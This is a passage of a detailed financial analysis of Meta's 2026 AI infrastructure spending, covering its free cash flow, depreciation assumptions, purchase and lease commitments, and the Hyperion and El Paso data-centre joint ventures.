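It isn't even clear what the premium was measured against. If "what we paid" means the rent Meta pays to a company such as CoreWeave, Meta could resell the capacity at a higher rate and keep the difference, with hardly any risk. If it means the purchase price of chips and buildings, Meta would still have to cover electricity, repairs and the cost of capital, so a small premium might leave it with a loss.

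Turning such offers down also has a cost. Suppose a chip costs Meta $100 to own for a given period and a tenant would pay $120. If Meta keeps the chip for itself, it gives up the $120, so its own use has to be worth more than that, and a higher offer would raise the threshold. Zuckerberg clearly thinks Meta's own use is worth more, since he expects the intelligence to be worth a multiple of the computing power. But an internal training run has no market price to test that belief against, and a company with an ambitious enough founder can always find another run to do.

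The option to sell spare capacity gives Meta reasonable protection if its own AI products disappoint while Anthropic's thrive, because Meta can then rent its chips to Anthropic. It offers little protection against a fall in demand for AI from every company, which is what people who ask about a crack in the boom are worried about. Meta would then have too many chips at the same time as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX, and customers would be giving capacity back. The market also depends on very few customers. Anthropic was already renting from SpaceX when it approached Meta, so if Anthropic's growth slowed, both companies could lose its business.

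### What one gigawatt has to earn

The value of the hedge depends on the rent Meta can charge. Suppose Meta builds a gigawatt of capacity for $55 billion, the middle of Huang's estimate, including $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. The table shows the yearly cost. It assumes that the equipment lasts five years, that the rest of the site lasts 20, and that whoever provides the money earns 8% a year on the part Meta has not yet repaid, as with a mortgage. Apart from Huang's estimate, the numbers are round assumptions, not Meta's own costs.

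| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | $35 billion over 5 years at 8% | $8.8 billion |
| Buildings, power supply and cooling | $20 billion over 20 years at 8% | $2.0 billion |
| Electricity | 1 gigawatt all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs | Round guess | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $12.0 billion |

Meta would have to collect about $12 billion a year to break even on a full site. Nearly three-quarters of this would pay for equipment. Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.6 billion a year, while a 20% rise in equipment prices would add about $1.8 billion. Huang made his estimate before Meta reported higher component prices, so the total may well be higher.

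By the same rough estimate, $5 billion a year from Anthropic would cover the full cost of about 0.4 gigawatts, and Anthropic would get less than that if Meta charged enough to make a profit. The lease that caused excitement in July would therefore have involved at most about a sixth of the capacity that Meta's 2026 budget would buy at Huang's prices.

Once Meta has built the site, it has already spent the $55 billion, and only the electricity and running costs, about $1.2 billion a year, depend on whether the site stays open. Meta would be better off accepting $3 billion a year in rent than switching the machines off, even though nobody would build a new site for that rent. At rents between $1.2 billion and $12 billion, landlords would keep every existing data centre running but have no reason to order another. Privorotsky was therefore right to watch rents, because a fall from $16 billion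 to $10 billion could stop landlords ordering new chips even while all their existing chips stayed in use.

This calculation assumes that Zuckerberg's premium is over the cost of building, and that tenants pay it off evenly over the five-year life of the chips. Even an empty site costs its owner $11.4 billion a year, which is everything in the table except electricity. A full site earns the yearly rent minus $0.6 billion for electricity. Dividing $11.4 billion by those earnings gives the share of the site that tenants must be paying for to cover the owner's costs.

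| Five years' rent compared with the $55 billion build cost | Rent per year for a full site | Utilisation at which the owner breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $11.0 billion | Loses money even when full |
| 10% more | $12.1 billion | 99% |
| 25% more | $13.8 billion | 87% |
| 50% more | $16.5 billion | 72% |
| Double | $22.0 billion | 53% |

Meta could still lose money if a tenant offered 5% more than Meta had paid. At a premium of 25%, which most people would call significant, Meta would make money only if it kept at least 87% of the site rented for five years. That is demanding, given that the Anthropic proposal covered only two years.

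Short leases are less dangerous if the first tenant pays well. If that tenant paid $16.5 billion a year for two years, the rent on a full site could then fall by almost half, to about $8.4 billion a year, for the remaining three years without Meta losing money overall. Early rents matter partly because chips lose value as newer ones appear, and nobody yet knows how quickly tenants will lose interest in the present generation. If a full site can earn $16.5 billion a year for seven years, the owner breaks even at 59% utilisation. Over five years, the break-even rate is 72%, and over three years the owner loses money even with every chip rented.

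## How the spending reaches profit and cash flow

In the second quarter of 2026, Meta made a profit of $15.8 billion but had only $784 million of free cash flow. Much of the gap exists because Meta pays for its servers long before it finishes deducting their cost from profit.

The accounts that Meta published in July give every step from one figure to the other.

| Second quarter of 2026 | $ million |
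|---|---|
| Net income (profit after tax) | 15,848 |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | 6,356 |
| Add back pay in Meta shares | 7,658 |
| Add back deferred tax | 1,445 |
| Changes in unpaid bills, and other items | 555 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **31,862** |
| Purchases of property and equipment | −30,116 |
| Principal payments on finance leases | −962 |
| **Free cash flow** | **784** |

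Operating cash flow starts with profit and adds back the charges that took no cash that quarter. These include depreciation on servers and buildings Meta had already bought, and amortisation, the same kind of charge for assets such as patents. They also include pay in shares, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The result was $31.86 billion. Meta then spent $30.12 billion on property and equipment and $0.96 billion on lease principal, which left $0.78 billion.

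Meta spent almost 98 cents of every dollar of operating cash flow on capex, up from 67 cents a year earlier. The rest didn't cover the $1.35 billion quarterly dividend. Meta also paid $4.28 billion in tax on employees' stock awards, withholding some of the shares and paying the tax authorities in cash. Free cash flow excludes this payment because Meta reports it under financing. After the dividend and this tax, Meta was about $4.9 billion short for the quarter, before any new borrowing.

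### Three quarters of 2026 against 2025

| $ billion | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Operating cash flow, 2026 | Capex, 2025 | Capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 24.0 | 32.2 | 13.7 | 19.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter | 25.6 | 31.9 | 17.0 | 31.1 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter | 30.0 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 10.6 | −2.1 |
| Nine months | 79.6 | 96.9 | 50.1 | 85.8 | 29.5 | 11.1 |

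Xinhua reported capex of $34.91 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.12 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies operating cash flow of $32.79 billion.

Over the nine months, Meta's business brought in $17 billion more cash than a year earlier, an increase of 22%. Capex rose by $36 billion, or 71%. On those totals, the business was doing well, but Meta increased its capex by about twice the amount of the extra cash.

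Operating cash flow hardly changed from quarter to quarter during 2026, although quarterly revenue rose from $56.3 billion to $64.6 billion. Year-over-year growth in operating cash flow slowed from 34% in the first quarter to 25% in the second and 9% in the third. Much of the second-quarter increase came from a smaller tax bill. Before tax payments, operating cash flow grew 9% that quarter, while revenue grew 28%. Tax can't explain much of the slow growth in the third quarter, because Meta had paid only $0.7 billion in tax a year earlier and so had little left to save (Meta, 2025).

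So heavy capex was the main reason that free cash flow disappeared, but Meta's running costs were also rising faster than its revenue.

### What the fourth quarter would take

To finish within its guidance, Meta would have to spend $49.2 billion to $59.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its largest quarterly operating cash flow since the start of 2025 was $36.2 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2025. The fourth quarter is normally its best because shops advertise heavily before Christmas.

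The next table subtracts that spending from three possible levels of operating cash flow. The calculations use Meta's guidance and past results, but none of the outcomes is a forecast by Meta.

| Operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow at the bottom of the guidance | Free cash flow at the top of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| $32.8 billion, as in the third quarter | −$16.4 billion | −$26.4 billion |
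| $36.2 billion, as a year earlier | −$13.0 billion | −$23.0 billion |
| $44.2 billion, 22% more than a year earlier | −$5.0 billion | −$15.0 billion |

Even the smallest of these shortfalls would be more than twice the one that drew so much attention in October. Meta would need 36% more operating cash flow than in the fourth quarter of 2025 to avoid a shortfall at the low end of its guidance. That seems unlikely, since operating cash flow rose 9% in the third quarter.

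Meta's free cash flow for all of 2026 may be close to zero, down from $43.6 billion in 2025. Meta generated $11.1 billion in the first nine months, so if it spends $140 billion over the full year, it needs about $43 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter to break even.

Roytburg predicted most of this in July. Meta then had $39 billion to $47 billion left to spend in each remaining quarter and was producing about $32 billion of operating cash flow, so Roytburg concluded that the second quarter would be the last of the year with positive free cash flow. The prediction was narrowly right for the third quarter. Meta spent $34.9 billion, less than the low end of that range, which is partly why the implied fourth-quarter spending is so large.

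### Tax and unpaid bills

Meta had more cash in 2026 partly because it paid less tax and delayed paying for things it already had. The tax saving is the easiest to measure. Meta paid $1.46 billion in income tax in the second quarter, down from $5.10 billion a year earlier. If it had paid the same amount as in that quarter of 2025, free cash flow would have been about minus $2.9 billion, and the first negative quarter would have come three months sooner.

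In October 2025 Meta told investors to expect a large fall in its federal tax payments under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US tax law passed that July. The law lets companies deduct the whole cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. In its accounts for shareholders, Meta instead spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. This difference is legal and ordinary. The lower tax offsets a little of the cost of the building programme. Meta would lose some of this benefit if it stopped building, because it would already have used up the deductions on its older equipment.

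Free cash flow also benefited from accrued expenses, which are costs that Meta has deducted from profit but not yet paid. A rise in these expenses added $5.9 billion to cash flow in the second quarter, compared with a $1.1 billion reduction a year earlier. The legal charge that Meta took that quarter probably accounts for some of the change. However, advertisers owed Meta $4.4 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, which reduced cash, and all the changes of this kind together added only $0.5 billion. Subtracting the $5.9 billion alone would put free cash flow at about minus $5 billion, which would be misleading because it ignores these offsetting changes.

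Meta often receives equipment before paying for it. The purchase counts toward capex and reduces free cash flow only when Meta pays. At the end of 2025, Meta had received but not yet paid for $9.3 billion of property and equipment, up from $7.1 billion a year before, according to edgar.tools, a site that collects company filings.

This gap appears to have grown a lot in 2026. The amount Meta owed its suppliers rose by $7.0 billion in the first half of the year, even though the part from everyday running costs fell slightly, so the increase most likely came from unpaid bills for chips and buildings. The value of Meta's property and equipment rose by $49.3 billion after about $12 billion of depreciation, so Meta must have added more than $60 billion of new assets. It paid only $49.1 billion for purchases in those six months. Unpaid bills would explain some of the difference, and finance leases,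 which add an asset at once but use cash gradually, presumably explain part of the rest.

Companies normally pay suppliers a month or two after delivery. When purchases are steady, each month's payments roughly equal the value of that month's deliveries, but when purchases are rising, payments are lower. Meta's capex in the first half may have understated the value of what it received by about $7 billion, and it will have to pay those bills regardless of what it orders next.

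### Why profit has felt so little of it yet

Depreciation and amortisation came to $6.4 billion in the second quarter, about a fifth of that quarter's capex of $31.1 billion. The charge rose 46% from a year earlier, while capex rose 83%.

Another reason for the lag is that depreciation doesn't begin until an asset is ready to use, so a half-built data centre uses a lot of cash before it adds any depreciation. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* puts Meta's construction in progress at $50.5 billion at the end of 2025, up from $26.8 billion a year earlier. That was more than a fifth of what Meta had paid for its property and equipment, and none of it had yet reduced profit through depreciation.

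A rough estimate of the added depreciation assumes that Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and that 60% of it goes on chips, servers and networking, in line with Huang's figures for the cost of a data centre. Axios reported a similar share at Microsoft, which put about two-thirds of its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors. Spreading the cost of $84 billion of equipment over five and a half years and $56 billion of buildings and other long-lived assets over 20 years would add about $18 billion a year once everything was in use. That would raise Meta's depreciation by about 70% from its second-quarter rate of $25 billion a year, minus the depreciation that ends as older servers are fully written off.

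That is uncomfortable but not ruinous for a company whose annual revenue was growing by more than $50 billion. But Meta may spend 50% more in 2027 than in 2026, and each year's purchases add new charges to those from earlier years.

### How long a server lasts

The estimate depends heavily on the useful life of five and a half years, which Meta itself uses for most of its servers and network equipment. Meta adopted that figure in January 2025, according to its annual report for that year, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta had previously used four to five years.

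When it made the change, Meta (2025) expected depreciation for the year to fall by about $2.9 billion. According to the annual report, the change saved $2.92 billion in depreciation and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. The depreciation saving equaled about 3.5% of Meta's 2025 operating income (profit before interest and tax), which was $83.3 billion.

Meta applied the new life to servers it already owned, which magnifies the saving from adding six months. Take a server that cost $100, has a five-year life and is three years old. It has $40 of cost left to deduct, at $20 a year for two years. If its life becomes five and a half years, the same $40 is spread over two and a half years, at $16 a year. A 10% longer life therefore cuts this server's yearly charge by 20%.

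The table shows the yearly depreciation charge on $100 billion of new servers, assuming they are worth nothing at the end of their lives.

| Life | Yearly charge | Extra charge compared with 5.5 years | Extra charge as a share of Meta's 2025 operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | $18.2 billion | | |
| 4 years | $25.0 billion | $6.8 billion | 8% |
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 18% |

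The round number is close to the actual figure. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools, though Meta had already written off some of that. If Meta added another $84 billion in 2026, the total cost would nearly double.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their equipment will stay useful for too long. Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two, so in his view a chip bought today will be out of date in two or three years, and a company that spreads its cost over five or six is delaying expenses. Burry estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Meta's profit would be about a fifth too high by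 2028. He had also bet against Nvidia's shares.

Nvidia, which also has an interest, answered that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. It pointed to the A100, a 2020 chip that customers were still running at high utilisation five years later. Owners can give the newest chips the hardest work, such as training large models, and move older ones to jobs that need less computing power.

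Burry's argument overlooks that a company will keep using an old chip after a better one is released, as long as the old chip's work is worth more than its electricity and upkeep. Meta can do this more easily than most companies because it can always give older chips some of the work of ranking posts and ads. The five-and-a-half-year figure also covers ordinary servers and networking equipment, which tend to age more slowly than AI chips.

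But Nvidia's evidence comes from a time when new chips are in short supply. Customers keep five-year-old chips busy when they can't get enough new ones, and might not do so if new ones were cheap and plentiful. A data centre also has a fixed supply of power, so an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to do several times the work. If power is Meta's scarcest resource, it may make sense to replace chips that still work. In January 2025, the same month that Meta lengthened its estimate, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five and gave the pace of AI development as a reason.

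Nobody can yet settle how long AI chips stay useful, because the first large purchases date from 2023 and haven't reached the age in dispute. Four years would be a plausible assumption for the AI chips alone, and three looks pessimistic while computing power remains scarce. The answer depends on the shortage, which is the important point for the wider boom. A glut would lower the rent on Meta's spare capacity and shorten the useful life of its chips, and Meta would then have to deduct their remaining cost from profit much sooner than planned.

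Assumptions about how long chips last don't change free cash flow in the year Meta buys them. Investors who distrust the depreciation figures can look at free cash flow instead, but in a year of rapid growth it makes the business look worse than it is, because it deducts the whole cost of a long-lived building in a single quarter. A chip's lifespan affects cash flow later, when Meta has to replace the chip. Keeping $100 billion of servers up to date would cost Meta about $18 billion a year if they last five and a half years and $33 billion if they last three.

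### The costs already in the accounts

Profit fell in 2026, but depreciation was not the main cause. Meta's costs in the second quarter were $15.0 billion higher than a year earlier, and depreciation and amortisation accounted for $2.0 billion of that. Two unusual items also added to costs: $2.40 billion of charges for legal proceedings and $1.18 billion of severance pay for staff laid off in May. In the third quarter, Meta took a much larger charge of $9.89 billion after agreeing in August to settle claims by US state attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health.

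The next table removes those three charges.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $56.3 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating income as reported | $22.9 billion | $18.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Legal and severance charges | | $3.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating income without them | $22.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $22.9 billion |
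| Share of revenue kept as operating income, without them | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Share kept in the same quarter of 2025, as reported | 41% | 43% | 40% |

Operating income fell 37% in the third quarter because of the settlement, not AI spending. Without the settlement, it would have risen 11%.

Even excluding the charges, operating income did not rise between the first quarter and the third. Quarterly revenue rose by $8.3 billion over that period, but ordinary costs grew by at least as much.

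Many of those costs relate to AI, though Meta doesn't report a total for them. On the July call, Li attributed the growth in costs to employee pay, infrastructure, legal costs and third-party AI tokens, in that order. She said the growth in pay, excluding severance, came from technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". Infrastructure costs included depreciation, data centre running costs and rent for other companies' clouds. The order has changed since October 2025, when Meta expected infrastructure to be the largest source of cost growth in 2026 and pay the second largest.

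Share-based pay rose 58% in the second quarter, to $7.7 billion, while the number of employees fell slightly, which gives some idea of how expensive the hiring was. Share-based pay per employee was roughly $101,000 for the three months, up from about $63,000 a year earlier. This average combines AI researchers with employees who receive far less, and the layoffs may also have affected it.

Research and development, which includes most of those engineers, cost $21.7 billion in the second quarter, 67% more than a year earlier. It fell to $20.1 billion in the third quarter, up 32% from a year earlier, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). The fall was probably partly due to the end of the severance payments and the departure of about 8,000 people. Cost of revenue, which includes much of the expense of running the data centres behind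 Meta's apps, rose by $2.0 billion from the second quarter to $13.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. This cost is harder to reverse because Meta can cut staff more easily than data centres.

The settlement reduces profit before it reduces cash, the reverse of a data centre. Meta deducted $9.89 billion from profit straight away but will pay over many years. It can't have paid much by the end of September, since operating cash flow was slightly higher in the third quarter than in the second. Gerut put the payments at about $18 billion over a decade, depending on whether TikTok and Google's YouTube cooperate. That averages nearly $2 billion a year that Meta could otherwise spend on data centres.

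Calling these charges unusual is also a little generous, because Meta took large legal charges in two consecutive quarters and more may follow. Hours before the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty is more than twice Meta's free cash flow for the first nine months of the year. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that Li had warned of further legal and regulatory risks, including more trials about young users.

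In July, before the settlement, Meta still expected its operating income to be higher in 2026 than in 2025. After the settlement charge, it would need fourth-quarter operating income of at least $28.6 billion to achieve this, 16% more than a year earlier. That is possible if revenue reaches the $73 billion to $76 billion Meta has forecast and the company takes no further large charge.

Net income is a poor guide to how the spending affects profit, because tax changes distorted it in both 2025 and 2026. Meta recorded an $8.03 billion tax benefit in the first quarter of 2026. It had taken a $15.93 billion noncash tax charge in the third quarter of 2025. Net income rose 264% in the third quarter of 2026, while operating income fell by more than a third, only because that charge had lowered the year-earlier figure.

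### How investors took the results

Meta's shares fell after the July results. Fortune (2026) reported a 4.2% drop to $560.85 in after-hours trading, and Roytburg reported a drop of as much as 10% before a partial recovery. The shares closed the next day down 8%.

Roytburg blamed the fall on earnings that missed forecasts because costs had grown 55%, and pointed out that Meta's apps had earned less than a year earlier despite higher revenue. The apps' operating income fell from $25.0 billion to $23.4 billion. The legal charge probably caused this decline, since the cases Meta warned investors about mostly concern its apps. Without the charge, the apps would have earned about $25.8 billion. Their operating income would still have grown only 3% while revenue grew 28%, so Roytburg's broader complaint holds.

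The profit miss may have had little to do with AI. According to Axios, analysts had expected net income of $18.8 billion, $3.0 billion more than Meta reported. The legal and severance charges came to $3.6 billion, or about $3.0 billion after tax at the 16% rate Meta paid that quarter. Analysts knew about the layoffs in advance and may have allowed for some of the severance, so the charges probably explain slightly less than the full gap. Still, the comparison suggests that Meta's AI costs were roughly what analysts had expected. The collapse in free cash flow seems a better explanation for the sell-off, along with Meta's lack of a cloud business like the one that helped Microsoft that evening.

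In October, profit missed forecasts by much more, but the shares rose. The Straits Times reported that profit was almost 50% below expectations and that the shares rose by up to 7%. *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026), a Korean report, gave a smaller miss, with earnings of $3.83 a share against a forecast of $5.75. The figures probably differ because some analysts had already deducted the settlement and others hadn't. Without the settlement, Meta would have earned $7.40 a share.

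Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion exceeded its July forecast of $61 billion to $64 billion, and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast was higher than analysts expected. Investors had known about the settlement for two months and had reason to expect negative free cash flow from Roytburg's arithmetic. Even so, Gerut quoted Otto, the S&P Global analyst, as saying before the results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for shareholders.

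## Leases, purchase commitments and joint ventures

Meta's quarterly capex excludes what the company has agreed to pay for later. From April through September 2026, Meta spent $66 billion on capex, while its commitments under leases that had not yet begun and contracts to buy goods and services rose by about $390 billion.

Some of those commitments will become capex when suppliers deliver the servers and Meta pays for them, so adding the whole sum to a capex forecast for 2027 would be a mistake. Rent under ordinary (operating) leases and fees for other companies' clouds are running costs, which never become capex but reduce operating cash flow. Meta also rents data centres from joint ventures that it partly owns, and it has given those ventures guarantees that are not included in either total.

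### What the two totals count

Suppose the baker signs a ten-year lease, at $20,000 a year, on a shop that the landlord hasn't built yet. The baker owes no rent until the landlord hands over the keys, so the balance sheet shows no debt. The notes to the accounts show a lease not yet commenced of $200,000, the total rent for the ten years. On the day the shop opens, the lease moves onto the balance sheet at a lower figure, because rent due in ten years is worth less than rent due now. At an interest rate of 6%, it would be about $147,000.

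*Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that handover of a data centre means a finished building with working cooling and power. A lease signed in 2026 on a hall that opens in 2029 therefore stays in the notes for three years. Meta's leases of this kind start between late 2026 and 2036 and run for up to 30 years.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, and the buyer generally can't cancel it. Meta's are mostly for cloud capacity from other companies, servers and network equipment, energy for data centres, and hardware for Reality Labs. Where the final amount can vary, Meta counts only the minimum. For that reason, 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, called the total conservative.

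| At the end of | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $35.3 billion | $30.1 billion | $65.3 billion |
| June 2025 | $52.6 billion | $28.0 billion | $80.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $58.1 billion | $81.2 billion | $139.3 billion |
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion | $628.3 billion |
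| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.3 billion |

The March 2026 figures come from Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator. The news site BTW Media gives the June figures from the next filing, and Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, gives those for September. The 2025 figures come from two pages of a site that collects company data, OpenCapital for the leases and OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments* for the purchases. (The second page labels its figures "thereafter", which would normally mean only the later years of a schedule, but its June 2023 figure matches the full total in Meta's accounts.)

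The combined total grew almost sixfold in the year to September 2026. It rose by $208 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $182 billion in the third, which was still more than five times Meta's capex for the quarter. Meta must have signed new contracts worth more than these increases, because a commitment leaves the total once Meta has paid it or the lease has begun.

Most of the third-quarter rise in leases came in July, when Meta signed about $68 billion of data-centre leases that start in 2027 and 2028 and last 18 to 20 years. 凤凰网 added these to the June figure and reported $347 billion of leases, but BTW Media warned against using that total because it mixes figures from two dates. The September figure was only about $9 billion higher than that total. Either Meta signed few large leases in August and September, or leases that began in those months offset the new ones.

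Press reports in October put Meta's total commitments at about $825 billion. That figure combines the two totals in the table, which add up to $810 billion, with a cloud contract worth up to $14.7 billion over five years. Meta had already disclosed the contract in its March filing and may not have to pay the full amount.

Alphabet reported $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Sean, about twice Meta's figure. The true gap is probably smaller, because Alphabet counts variable contracts at their maximum and Meta counts them at their minimum. Meta stands out more for its leases, which were more than twice as large as either Alphabet's or Amazon's.

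### When the payments fall due

Meta's purchase commitments used to be mostly short-term orders. In June 2023, they totaled $19.7 billion, with 63% due within six months, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2023), a note in Meta's accounts. By September 2026, the total was 23 times as large, and 63% of it was due after the end of 2027.

The amount due soon has also grown quickly. In March 2026 Meta had $47.7 billion of purchase commitments due in 2027. By June the figure was $81.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the October filing, and by September it was $121.4 billion. These figures exclude rent on the leases that start by then.

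Another $45.9 billion was due in the last three months of 2026, close to the $49 billion that Meta has to spend on capex in that quarter to reach the bottom of its guidance. The two figures don't cover exactly the same items, because some of the commitments are for cloud services and energy. But they suggest that by October Meta had already contracted for much of its planned fourth-quarter spending, so a decision that month to cut back would have had little effect on the year's capex.

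It is harder to tell when the lease payments fall due, because Meta publishes only the total, the range of start dates and the range of terms. As a rough guide, the $68 billion in July leases would come to between $3.4 billion and $3.8 billion a year if spread evenly over 18 to 20 years.

### Hyperion, from construction to exit

In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to build and own the Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network connections, excluding chips, at about $27 billion. The partners pay this cost in proportion to their stakes.

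Meta had already started building, so it contributed the land and the unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion of that to Meta. If the $7 billion bought 80%, the venture was worth about $8.75 billion after that payment, and Meta's 20% was worth about $1.75 billion. The assets Meta contributed must therefore have been worth roughly $4.75 billion. Meta's accounts valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to the $1.75 billion estimate.

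Blue Owl's side does the borrowing, and Meta neither owes the debt nor shows it on its balance sheet. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025), an announcement by Blue Owl's lawyers, describes bonds sold privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and a few others. Telecomlive's *Meta’s backstop is linchpin for $26 billion AI data-center deal* puts the debt at $26 billion. Blue Owl's share of the construction cost is $21.6 billion, and the difference presumably covers financing costs and interest until the rent begins.

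Meta starts paying rent when the leases begin in 2029. Each building has its own lease with an initial term of four years. Meta has disclosed total rent across the buildings of about $12.31 billion for those four years, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. It can renew each lease until it has occupied the building for 20 years. Meta has committed to only the first four years, although Telecomlive describes the arrangement as a 20-year lease. At the same rent, 20 years would cost about $62 billion.

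Four years is unusually short for a lease on one of the largest data centres, which normally lasts at least ten, according to the property news site Bisnow. Bisnow also reports that Meta's leaders value the option to leave because they don't know how much computing Meta will need for AI training in the long run. But four years of rent would cover less than half of the campus's construction cost. Without some other protection, lenders would be relying on Meta choosing to stay, or on finding another tenant of the same size for a site in rural Louisiana in 2033.

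The residual value guarantee provides that protection. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease during the first 16 years, and certain other conditions hold, it must make up any shortfall between the building's value at that time and an agreed threshold. The thresholds for the whole campus total about $28 billion and decline over time. Telecomlive reports that the guarantee made "all the difference" in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

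The table shows what Meta would pay if it left every building after four years. The payments are upper limits because the table uses the full $28 billion.

| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Payment under the guarantee | Payment plus four years' rent |
|---|---|---|
| $28 billion or more | Nothing | $12.3 billion |
| $21 billion | $7 billion | $19.3 billion |
| $14 billion | $14 billion | $26.3 billion |
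| Nothing | $28 billion | $40.3 billion |

Meta can leave cheaply if the campus has kept its value, which would require that somebody else wants it. In an industry-wide glut, the campus would have lost much of its value, so the option to leave would help Meta much less, as would the option to sell spare capacity. Leaving a worthless campus could cost as much as nine more years of rent, and Meta would have to pay it much sooner.

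Meta could also lose money on its own stake. In its March 2026 filing, Meta put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion. That includes the $2.37 billion value of its stake, the $12.31 billion of rent and the $28 billion guarantee. The remaining amount, about $3.3 billion, is for construction costs Meta has yet to contribute.

### The same arrangement in Texas

Meta used almost the same design in July 2026, when it formed a venture with BlackRock to build a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso. According to Meta (2026), funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta expects the campus to cost about $14 billion and to begin opening in 2028. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion. BlackRock contributed $4.9 billion in cash, about $1 billion of which went to Meta to bring the stakes to the agreed split.

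The leases again last four years, and four options to extend could bring them to 20 years in total. Meta's guarantee again covers the first 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $13 billion and also declines. BlackRock is funding part of its investment with $12.5 billion of debt. In both ventures the guarantee starts slightly above the reported debt, which suggests that it is meant mainly to protect the lenders.

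The two guarantees come to about $41 billion, and they are not part of the $825 billion in the press reports.

The ventures lower Meta's capex only modestly. The partners are due to pay about $33 billion of the $41 billion construction cost. If Meta had built both sites alone and spread that $33 billion over the construction period, its capex would have been perhaps $8 billion to $10 billion a year higher. That would have been enough to turn its 2026 free cash flow clearly negative, but it is small compared with a $140 billion budget. Meta would still have to fill El Paso with chips and networking equipment, which would count as capex. At Huang's prices, this would cost about $35 billion, two and a half times as much as the campus.

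### Is this hidden debt?

Critics say Meta has borrowed heavily off its balance sheet. Prior (2026) argued in *Big Tech's $1.65 Trillion In Off-Balance-Sheet AI Commitments Demands Investor Scrutiny* that five technology companies had "quietly accumulated" these commitments. 金融界 quoted market strategist Larry McDonald as saying that Meta's off-balance-sheet financing had grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion, and that keeping it off the balance sheet had reduced the effect of AI spending on free cash flow.

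McDonald's comparison seems to exaggerate the growth. The $35 billion matches Meta's uncommenced leases alone in March 2025, while the $600 billion is close to its leases and purchase commitments together in June 2026. Counting both kinds of contract at both dates gives a rise from $65 billion to $628 billion, which is nearly tenfold rather than seventeenfold. Calling an order for servers "financing" is also odd, since nobody has lent Meta anything. Meta will pay when the servers arrive, and the payment will reduce its free cash flow.

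The critics have a better case on the joint ventures. In *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* (2026), a blogger objected that Meta records nothing for the Hyperion guarantee because it doesn't consider a payment "probable". This test is quite lenient. If Meta had a 30% chance of owing $10 billion, a cautious investor would set aside $3 billion, but the balance sheet would show zero. The blogger's $27 billion figure was also too low, because Meta puts its maximum loss at $46 billion.

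The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet because of a judgement about control. Under US accounting rules, a company must include a venture like this in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect the venture's finances and has a significant share of the gains or losses. Meta manages the construction and the property, will occupy the whole campus and has guaranteed much of its value. But it concluded that the most important decisions are about finding later tenants and selling buildings, and that it doesn't control those. The conclusion is defensible, because those decisions would determine how much anyone recovered if Meta left. Until then, however, the venture's income depends on whether Meta renews its leases, which only Meta can decide. For estimating what Meta could lose, it is therefore probably more accurate to treat most of the Hyperion debt as Meta's.

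Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s $27B Hyperion Campus* makes the case for the structure, which lets Meta smooth its capex and share risk with investors while keeping control of construction. The investors take on some risk because the guarantee shrinks every year, ends after 16 years and applies only under certain conditions. In the early years, though, Meta bears most of the risk that the campus loses value.

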